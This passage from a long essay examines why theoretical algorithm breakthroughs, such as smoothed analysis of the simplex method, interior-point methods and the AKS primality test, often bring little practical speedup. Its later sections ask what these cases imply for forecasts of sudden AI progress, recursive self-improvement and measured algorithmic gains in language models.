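Here T is the running time, g is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and σ sets the size of the noise. If σ is zero, the formula gives the worst-case running time. If σ is very large, the noise swamps the input, and the formula gives the average running time over random inputs.

A hypothetical algorithm takes a number between 0 and 1 as input. It finishes in 100 steps unless the input falls in one narrow strip, where it takes a billion. Noise randomly shifts the input by up to 0.001 in either direction.

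| Number of steps | Slow strip 2 × 10^−12 wide | Slow strip 0.01 wide |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Smoothed | 101 | 1 billion |
| Average over all inputs | 100 | 10 million |

The noise leaves the opponent's input inside an extremely thin strip of slow inputs only once in a billion times, but if the strip is wider than the noise, the opponent can aim for the middle and always hit it. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* compares this to blurring a graph of running time against input, which flattens thin spikes but not broad ones.

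### The simplex method with noisy data

Spielman and Teng analysed the shadow-vertex rule for choosing the next corner. The rule starts from the best corner for some simpler goal and gradually shifts the goal towards the real one. For the bakery with nine hours of oven time, the simpler goal could be to bake as much bread as possible, which makes (5, 0) the best corner. Adding the real profit, 2x + 3y, to the amount of bread, x, gives 3x + 3y, which makes every plan on the edge between (5, 0) and (3, 2) equally good. With any more weight on profit, (3, 2) is best, so the rule moves there and stops.

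With more variables, all the corners on this route lie on the outline of a two-dimensional shadow of the feasible region, so the route can't have more corners than the outline. The outline's turns add up to 360 degrees, so if it has 2^50 corners, the average turn is about 3 × 10^−13 degrees. Small random changes to the constraints will almost certainly destroy such fine detail. Spielman and Teng proved that the expected number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of variables d, the number of constraints n, and 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the random changes.

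Their polynomial was enormous, and others spent two decades reducing it. The table compares their bound with the two most recent bounds in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025). It ignores constant factors and smaller terms, and σ is relative to the size of the numbers in each constraint.

| | Bound on expected steps | Doubling d and n, when both are large | Halving the noise | Value for d = 10, n = 20, σ = 0.01 |
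|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng, 2001 | σ^−30 d^55 n^86 | 3 × 10^42 times more | 1 billion times more | 10^227 |
| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2023 | σ^−1.5 d^3.25 (log n)^1.75 | about 10 times more | 2.8 times more | 12 million |
| Bach and Huiberts, 2025 | σ^−0.5 d^2.75 (log n)^1.75 | about 7 times more | 1.4 times more | 38,000 |

In the last column, each corner is a point where ten of the twenty constraints meet, so there are at most 184,756 corners. Visiting every corner would take far fewer steps than Spielman and Teng's bound allows. They admitted in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* that their proofs were very loose and the polynomial was "quite large", and said they had not tried to optimise the polynomial.

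Earlier proofs fixed both goals and relied entirely on noise in the data to rule out awkward shadows. Bach and Huiberts improved the bound by choosing the simpler starting goal at random. They also proved that, under any rule for choosing corners, the number of steps must sometimes grow at least about as fast as σ^−0.5 as the noise σ shrinks.

The best smoothed bound on the number of steps the simplex method takes is optimal only in how it depends on the noise, σ, although the subtitle of Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) says the leading approach to the method "can't get any better". For d variables, the upper bound grows as d^2.75 and the lower bound as d^0.5, so a wide gap remains. The lower bound also applies to linear programs with (4/σ)^d constraints, which is about 10^26 for ten variables and noise of 0.01. In practice, the number of steps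 grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and no smoothed bound yet explains that.

### What the noise leaves unexplained

In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), Bach, Black, Huiberts and a colleague question whether random noise is a good model of real linear programs. They point out that typically fewer than 0.1 per cent of the entries in a real constraint matrix are non-zero, while the noise in the model makes every entry non-zero. Spielman and Teng had suggested adding noise only to the non-zero entries. But even with this kind of noise, the simplex method still takes exponentially many steps on a version of Klee and Minty's problem if it uses Bland's rule, which always picks the first eligible variable in a fixed order.

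The model is also misleading about precision. Its bounds improve as the noise increases, which implies that rounding the data more crudely should help, but solver manuals tell users to supply numbers as precisely as possible. Bach and colleagues cite the test problem PILOT4, in which the coefficients of one constraint look like arbitrary seven-digit measurements. Changing them at random by as little as 0.1 per cent makes the original solution miss the constraint's limit by an average of 150 per cent.

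The noise that smoothed analysis adds to a linear program breaks up corners where many constraints meet. Real linear programs are full of such corners, including the airlift plan on which two simplex codes stalled for thousands of steps. Smoothed analysis therefore leaves out one of the main ways the simplex method goes wrong in practice.

Bach and colleagues look for the randomness in the solver instead of the data. Solvers accept answers that break a constraint by a small tolerance, usually around 10^−6, and many use this freedom to change limits or costs slightly at random. Developers of Gurobi and MOSEK confirmed that all their simplex codes do this. Bach and colleagues proved that a simplex method that makes these changes takes a polynomial expected number of steps on well-scaled models, while leaving the constraint matrix, including its zeros, unchanged.

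Their bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the size of the changes, so making the changes a hundred times larger reduces the bound about tenfold. Bixby had reported that larger changes seemed to work better, but nobody had a theoretical explanation. The bound also depends on the average width of the feasible region, which they measured on public test models. Most of the mixed-integer models were no wider than a unit cube with the same number of variables, though a few were far wider.

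This theory is a more convincing account of real solvers, but it doesn't predict their speed. For a model with 1,000 variables, 2,000 constraints, the width of a unit cube and the usual tolerance, the bound is billions of steps even if we ignore its constant factor, while experience suggests the solver would take thousands. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow-vertex rule, which few solvers use. Both theories help explain why exponential running times are rare, and therefore why eliminating them brought users so little.

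### A better guarantee instead of a faster program

The AKS test gave a firmer guarantee to people who could already test quickly whether a number was prime. The 2020 improvement on Christofides's method shortened the longest tour the method could return, but by an amount too small to measure. Spielman and Teng's theorem in smoothed analysis explained why the simplex method is fast but did not make it faster.

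Many of the theorems that disappoint in practice are about speed. Duan and colleagues proved that their shortest-path method needs fewer steps than Dijkstra's on large enough sparse networks, but those networks are larger than the ones programmers ordinarily work with, so they have little reason to use it.

### Rivals that keep improving

Each new interior-point code had to beat simplex codes that were getting faster too. Homomorphic encryption had no such competitor, since no earlier encryption scheme allowed arbitrary computations on encrypted data, so it has been slow to spread for other reasons.

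Economists call it the sailing ship effect when an old technology improves because a new one threatens to replace it. The name comes from the nineteenth-century contest between sail and steam, which lasted some sixty years according to *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2023). Sailing ships improved a great deal in that time, but it is hard to show that steam was the reason.

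Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two supposedly classic examples of the sailing ship effect, in which firms deliberately speed up work on their old technology in response to a threat. He found the effect in neither case. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, could not find it even among sailing ships, which he argues had modernised before steam was a serious competitor.

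Logbooks show that sailing ships could improve without the threat of steam. Using daily entries from 1750 to 1850, Kelly and Ó Gráda found in *Speed Under Sail During the Early Industrial Revolution* that British ships sailed considerably faster in moderate to strong winds after the 1770s. The main cause was the copper plating of hulls, which began in the 1780s, long before steamships crossed oceans. This doesn't rule out a later response to steam, and De Liso and colleagues report that their own statistical analysis confirms one, so the question remains open.

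Bixby's view that Karmarkar's challenge revived the simplex method is hard to prove, because computers also had more memory by then and new software companies were competing with IBM. The order of events can also mislead. ECPP improved greatly in 2003, the year after AKS appeared, but AKS was much too slow to compete with it.

Developers of a new method have to beat the old one regardless of why it is improving, but the reason matters for judging the theorem. If Karmarkar's result did prompt the improvements, it helped people who never ran an interior-point method, and comparing the two methods' speeds misses that benefit.

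### Missing companions

Fiacco and McCormick's 1968 theory of interior-point methods was, in Shanno's words, "well in advance" of the computational tools. For a linear program with 2,000 constraints, the triangular matrix that an interior-point code computes at each step can have two million entries. At eight bytes each, they take up 16 megabytes, more than the main memory of computers at the time.

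Wright notes that barrier methods were widely used in the 1960s for problems with nonlinear constraints, until methods that seemed more efficient replaced them in the 1970s. So the missing tools were a greater obstacle in linear programming, where the simplex method had set a higher standard.

Changes in hardware can also make a theorem less useful. Strassen's method saves multiplications, but recent graphics processors have circuits that make standard multiplication very fast. Better hardware makes little difference to the comparison between AKS and ECPP, because it speeds up both.

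### A bottleneck elsewhere in the task

Suppose a barrier code for linear programming spends 40 minutes on its barrier steps and 60 on crossover, which moves the solution to a corner of the feasible region. If a graphics processor makes the barrier steps ten times faster, the whole run drops from 100 minutes to 64, a speedup of only about 1.56 times. Even if the barrier steps took no time at all, the run would still take an hour because of crossover.

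This is an example of Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding more processors. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. The table gives the result for a step that becomes 1.11 times faster, the best measured gain from one level of Strassen's method on the V100 graphics processor, and for two larger gains.

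| Share of total time | Step 1.11 times faster | Step 10 times faster | Step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.005 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 1.04 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.11 | 9.2 | 100 |

Amdahl's law can't explain why the new shortest-path method was slower than Dijkstra's in the tests by Castro and colleagues. The shortest-path calculation was the whole task, so no other step could have limited the speedup.

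A step's share of the running time can also change with the size of the input. Suppose a step takes 40 per cent of the time and grows as n^3, while the rest of the program grows as n^2. On inputs ten times as large, the step takes 87 per cent of the time, and making it ten times faster speeds up the whole program 4.6 times. People who move to larger problems may therefore gain much more from a faster step than those who keep solving the same ones.

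### Secrecy, patents and the cost of rewriting software

AT&T's secrecy and its patent on Karmarkar's method probably didn't delay interior-point methods for long, since Shanno and his partners soon wrote a barrier code for CPLEX. Shanno points out that a patent on interior-point methods in general should not have been possible, because American law excluded anything that had been public for a year or more, and Fiacco and McCormick's book was twenty years old.

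IBM put the fast Fourier transform in the public domain, and it spread quickly. Anyone was free to program AKS too, but that wasn't enough to make it spread.

Rewriting software costs money, and a small speed-up may never save enough to cover it. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on computing for some task, and a new method would cost $50,000 to install. The company would recover that cost in five years if the method cut the running cost by 10 per cent, and in less than seven months if it cut the running cost to a tenth. This helps to explain why the fast Fourier transform, which required replacing only a single subroutine, spread sooner than turbo codes, which needed new phones and networks.

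### Which causes delay a gain and which prevent it

The next table shows how the seven causes apply to the main cases. The entries are judgements, and "main" marks a cause that could largely explain the result on its own.

| Case | Constants | Rare worst case | Guarantee only | Strong rival | Missing companions | Bottleneck elsewhere | Secrecy, patents, rewriting | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
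| Ellipsoid method | | main | partly | main | | | | no faster solver |
| Interior-point methods | | partly | | main | main | partly | partly | wide use after a delay |
| AKS primality test | partly | partly | main | main | | | | hardly used |
| Whole-number multiplication in n log n steps | main | | | partly | | | | unused |
| Strassen's matrix multiplication | partly | | | main | partly | partly | | small gains |
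| Shortest paths, 2025 | main | | | partly | | | | slower in tests |
| Travelling salesman guarantee, 2020 | | | main | partly | | | | no practical gain |
| Gallager's codes | | | | partly | main | | | wide use after 40 years |
| Turbo codes | | | | | partly | | main | wide use after 10 years |
| Homomorphic encryption | main | | | | partly | | | narrow use after 15 years |
| Fast Fourier transform, 1965 | | | | | | | | wide use within 2 years |

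None of these causes applied to the fast Fourier transform, which succeeded, and that is some evidence that they matter. But the number of causes doesn't predict the outcome. Interior-point methods succeeded despite five of them, while the travelling salesman theorem had no effect on practice even though only two applied.

Missing supporting technology, secrecy, patents and the work of rewriting software usually only delay a gain, because hardware improves, patents expire, and companies eventually replace old software. But a breakthrough that only improves a rare worst case or a theoretical guarantee may never make programs faster. Users already have fast programs for the inputs they care about, and the new bound won't become more useful to them with time.

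Large constants, rival methods and bottlenecks can either delay a theoretical gain or keep it out of practice altogether. A large constant only delays the gain if researchers later reduce it, as they did for Gentry's fully homomorphic encryption. Otherwise, the new algorithm may be faster only on inputs larger than any that exist. A good rival delays a new method that is improving faster, but it can shut out one that is already slower and whose running time also grows more quickly with input size, as the ECPP primality test has done to AKS. A bottleneck elsewhere in the task limits the gain until someone speeds up the other steps or users move on to problems in which the improved step takes more of the time.

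## What do these cases show about sudden advances in AI?

Some researchers expect AI to jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a year or less, through a new idea or a rapid series of ideas from AI systems improving their own software. Sceptics can argue from the history of algorithms that a single insight seems unlikely to cause such a jump. Five years passed before Karmarkar's theorem led to a program that solved problems the simplex codes couldn't, and the AKS test hardly changed practice at all. This is a good argument against a jump from a theorem, but a weaker one against a jump from experiments. Evidence from language models suggests that computing power may limit progress instead, since some of the largest gains appeared only with ever more of it.

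### Who has made the argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Grace's 2013 survey to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics", according to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*. This is the study of how much an AI system would gain by putting its effort into improving itself. Grace found fairly smooth progress, with algorithms contributing about as much as hardware or somewhat less. If better algorithms had usually brought huge, sudden gains, that would have been a reason to expect the same from a self-improving AI system.

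The economist Robin Hanson saw a draft and drew the sceptical conclusion in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*. He found it odd that hardware and algorithms had improved at similar rates, since huge companies make hardware while many small groups of specialists make algorithms. He thought the best explanation was that people always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but can't explore most of them on existing computers. If so, algorithms can't get far ahead of hardware, and self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains. Hanson later added that people may already know better algorithms with too much overhead for small machines, and switch to them as machines grow. Hardware growth may therefore let users reach the crossover sizes of one algorithm after another.

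Hanson's theory predicts that algorithms that must run one step at a time will improve more slowly once single processors stop getting much faster, while parallel ones keep improving. Linear programming fits this reasonably well. Its standard algorithms have hardly improved since 2004, but first-order methods for graphics processors are improving quickly.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has argued from running times instead of history. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N^2 units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as its designers does two units in the time they took to do one, so it can design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4. That is only 70 per cent of its own intelligence, and each later generation is less intelligent than the one before.

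Gwern Branwen quotes this calculation in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and objects that it assumes fixed resources. Given twice as long, the AI could do four units of work and design an AI as capable as itself. He also objects that growth rates leave out constant factors, typical inputs and approximate answers. A bad worst-case bound needn't hold an AI back, just as it seldom hurt users of the simplex method, so complexity theory alone can't rule a sudden advance in or out.

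### Trials instead of proofs

Developers adopted the Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, because it did better in tests than LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Nobody adopted it because of a proved bound. An idea like the AKS test, which has a fine theoretical guarantee but runs slowly, would never count as a breakthrough in machine learning. The better precedents are the fast Fourier transform and turbo codes, which worked well as soon as people tried them. This objection greatly weakens the comparison with galactic algorithms, but not the comparison with working methods that still took years to spread.

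However, a trial on a small model, like an asymptotic bound, may be evidence about performance at the wrong size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small training runs but hurt large ones. A method that would have been excellent at full size can also do poorly in a small trial, and developers may then discard it.

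### How far do the cases generalise?

Linear programming and SAT solving are narrow problems that specialists have refined for decades. General AI is a younger field, where a simple change of approach might still bring a large gain. Liu's finding that most textbook problem families already have the best possible asymptotic running time supports this contrast, because nobody knows of a comparable limit for learning. But maturity is easy to misjudge. In 1984, experts thought the simplex method was fully developed, and linear programming codes then became thousands of times faster.

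Steady work elsewhere on a narrow problem can also produce a sudden gain in a branch of AI. The evidence here is an anecdote from a discussion of Grace's report. One reader recalled that researchers in AI planning once made programs about ten times faster by translating their problems into SAT and running a SAT solver, and that programs written specially for planning caught up within a year.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Karmarkar's method and AKS are famous partly because they disappointed people, so they can't show how often breakthroughs disappoint. Another participant in the discussion of Grace's report suggested that her domains came from "under the streetlight", where data were easiest to find. A talk cited in the same discussion claimed an improvement of 20 orders of magnitude in three years in verifiable computation, which lets a user check a calculation done on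 someone else's computer. Sherry and Thompson's broader survey also contains enormous jumps, though often only over brute force. A fair sample would therefore include some jumps, and nobody knows how many users would have noticed.

### Could AI shorten the delay?

Much of the delay in these cases came from programming, testing and persuading people to switch. AI systems might do that work far faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that millions of automated researchers could plausibly compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less (quoted in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025).

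CPLEX 6.5 is the best historical support for this. Its tenfold gain came from ideas that had been in print for up to 40 years but had not been programmed well. A company with automated programmers might have achieved the same gain decades earlier, if the computers of the time allowed it. If AI research has a similar stock of neglected ideas, automated engineers could use many of them at once, and users would see a jump even though none of the ideas was new.

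Other delays would remain. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, a discussion of growth and automation, imagines sending more and more engineers to speed up an assembly line. There is a limit to how much any number of engineers can improve it in five minutes, because some steps have to follow others. Faster programmers would also have done little for AKS, because its potential users already had a better method. And developers may have to pay for a large training run to find out whether an idea works at that scale.

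### How fast do language models improve?

Language models offer a more direct test than any of these analogies. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much less computation is needed each year to train a model to a given level of performance. If training takes a third as much computation as it did the year before, progress is threefold.

The estimates vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses in his article for Epoch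 AI that progress is about tenfold a year, including post-training (the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length).

At the low end, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each period from 2019 to 2025. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) also ran small experiments and extrapolated the results to the size of real training runs.

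| Estimate | Yearly gain | Stated range | Gain over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 | 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | | 41 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 times | 1.5 to 64 | 180 times |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 100,000 times |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | | 1 million to 780 million times |

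The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A reader of the LessWrong version of MIRI's article objected that its high figure depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a huge advance on them. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training computation, which works out to an efficiency gain of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that Ho's 2024 method, which treated all laboratories as equally advanced at any given time, might have overstated the growth rate by as much as nine times.

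The term "algorithmic" is also partly inaccurate. Patel and Han found that better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, while better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Ho mentions DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one. It kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent of the computation to train, not counting the computation used to train the larger model. Gains like this do more to help followers catch up than to help leaders move ahead.

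Language models have progressed faster than algorithms for a typical textbook problem. Even the lowest estimate in the table is a gain of 57 per cent a year, against 15 per cent for Sherry and Thompson's median algorithm family on inputs of a million items. But we can't tell from a yearly average whether the gains arrived smoothly or in a few large steps.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace where the gains came from. They started with a small Transformer and replaced modern components, such as the activation function and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model during training), with older ones. Most changes accounted for a gain of less than a factor of two. The separate gains for every change since the LSTM multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. These improvements could not account for the 22,000-fold gain that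 Ho's group had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and compared how fast each improved with more computation. The measure was the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After subtracting 1.9, an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, they fitted the curves

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

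early Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Transformer has the worse constant and the better exponent, just like a new algorithm with a better bound. Setting the two curves equal gives the crossover:

C = (74.9/39.7)^(1/(0.089 − 0.067)) ≈ 3 × 10^12 operations.

The crossover is a rough estimate, because it lies below the fitted range and the exponents are rounded. But a V100 graphics processor could do that many operations in about a fifth of a second, and language models passed the crossover before anyone had trained a useful Transformer. Galactic algorithms, by contrast, have crossover sizes far beyond any real input.

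The advantage keeps growing beyond the crossover. Gundlach and colleagues found a second gain of this kind in how developers divide computation between a larger model and more training text. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the computation would make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 showed that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. The table applies the published formulas.

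| Operations used in training | Early Transformer over LSTM | Chinchilla rule over the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 60 times | 1.1 times |
| 10^20 | 280 times | 1.2 times |
| 10^22 | 1,300 times | 3.4 times |
| 10^24 | 5,800 times | 18 times |

The first column of gains already includes the second because the experiments divided the computation well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the Chinchilla correction took so long partly because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it required many expensive runs.

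Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over LSTMs at 3,360 times for a typical large training run of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of it. Measured progress can therefore continue without any new ideas. If developers keep using the same Transformer and train larger models, its measured advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year, even though it is no better than the previous year's Transformer.

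The exact total is unreliable. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the result depends on extrapolating the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, and an earlier version of the paper put it above 20,000. Better tuning of large LSTMs might also shrink the gap. Still, the two changes account for most of the gain in all of those tests. Forethought argues that the paper may understate the effect of scale, because it counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. Other studies estimate that gain at 7 or 20 times in large runs.

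### Does dependence on scale make a jump less likely?

If the largest gains need more computation, an AI system that discovers a brilliant method can't benefit fully until someone builds the computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 makes no difference until T passes 100. Hanson's guess that hardware sets the pace for algorithms would then be roughly right, and progress would be gradual for a reason that has little to do with slow programmers.

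The same article gives another explanation for the pattern, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If computation had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found other improvements. If so, the history of the Transformer is weak evidence of what a fixed set of computers could achieve.

Forethought points out that dependence on scale could even make a jump more likely. If each level of computation makes new kinds of improvement possible, the gains available at the next level may be much larger than any so far, and past rates of progress are a poor guide to their size. A large stock of computers would already be in place when AI systems began looking for these improvements.

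Byrnes reads the slow record differently. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers soon get close to the best that any given approach can do. He expects that a new approach needing little computation will eventually replace language models. If researchers also brought that approach close to its limit quickly, the result would be a sudden jump. He admits he isn't an expert on training language models, and his prediction depends mostly on what he expects of the new approach. The history of algorithms offers no evidence for those expectations.

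Ho puts the dispute in terms of returns to research. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, then AI systems that do research can set off an accelerating loop. If efficiency less than doubles, the loop dies out. Published estimates of these returns fall on both sides of the threshold. Faster measured progress raises the estimates, but they also include gains that came from larger computers rather than from research, and correcting this lowers them. Ho concludes that a runaway loop is less likely than he used to think, though he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at about 15 per cent.

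### Theorems and code written by AI

AI systems now produce both proofs and faster programs, and the history of algorithms suggests treating the two very differently. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reporting that its model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's statement that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation and that people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances too. These are the companies' own accounts, though outside mathematicians have confirmed one later result, OpenAI's 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication.

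If AI made theorems much easier to prove, the sceptical argument would change only modestly, because a shortage of theorems has rarely limited computing. The 9/4 bound, for example, has so far led only to a galactic algorithm. A large number of new theorems should include some as useful as the fast Fourier transform, but nobody knows how many. AI would change the argument more if it could also turn impractical methods into fast programs, as Karmarkar's successors did, but within weeks.

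Faster code has an immediate effect. The clearest example is AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind reports cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Engineering of this kind used to delay new methods, and here an AI system did some of it on the software that trains AI. But the gain is small, and halving the training time would take about 69 savings of that size. Byrnes also argues that such tuning has a limit. If a training run already uses 60 per cent of its processors' capacity, perfect code could make it at most 1.67 times faster.

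Better training data may be a more promising target for automated research. Patel and Han cite a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in data are the kind AI systems could find by trying variations and measuring the results. This work doesn't require a theorem or a new design, and in Patel and Han's experiments better data contributed more than three times as much as better models. However, their runs were small, and they expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which can absorb much more text of mixed quality.
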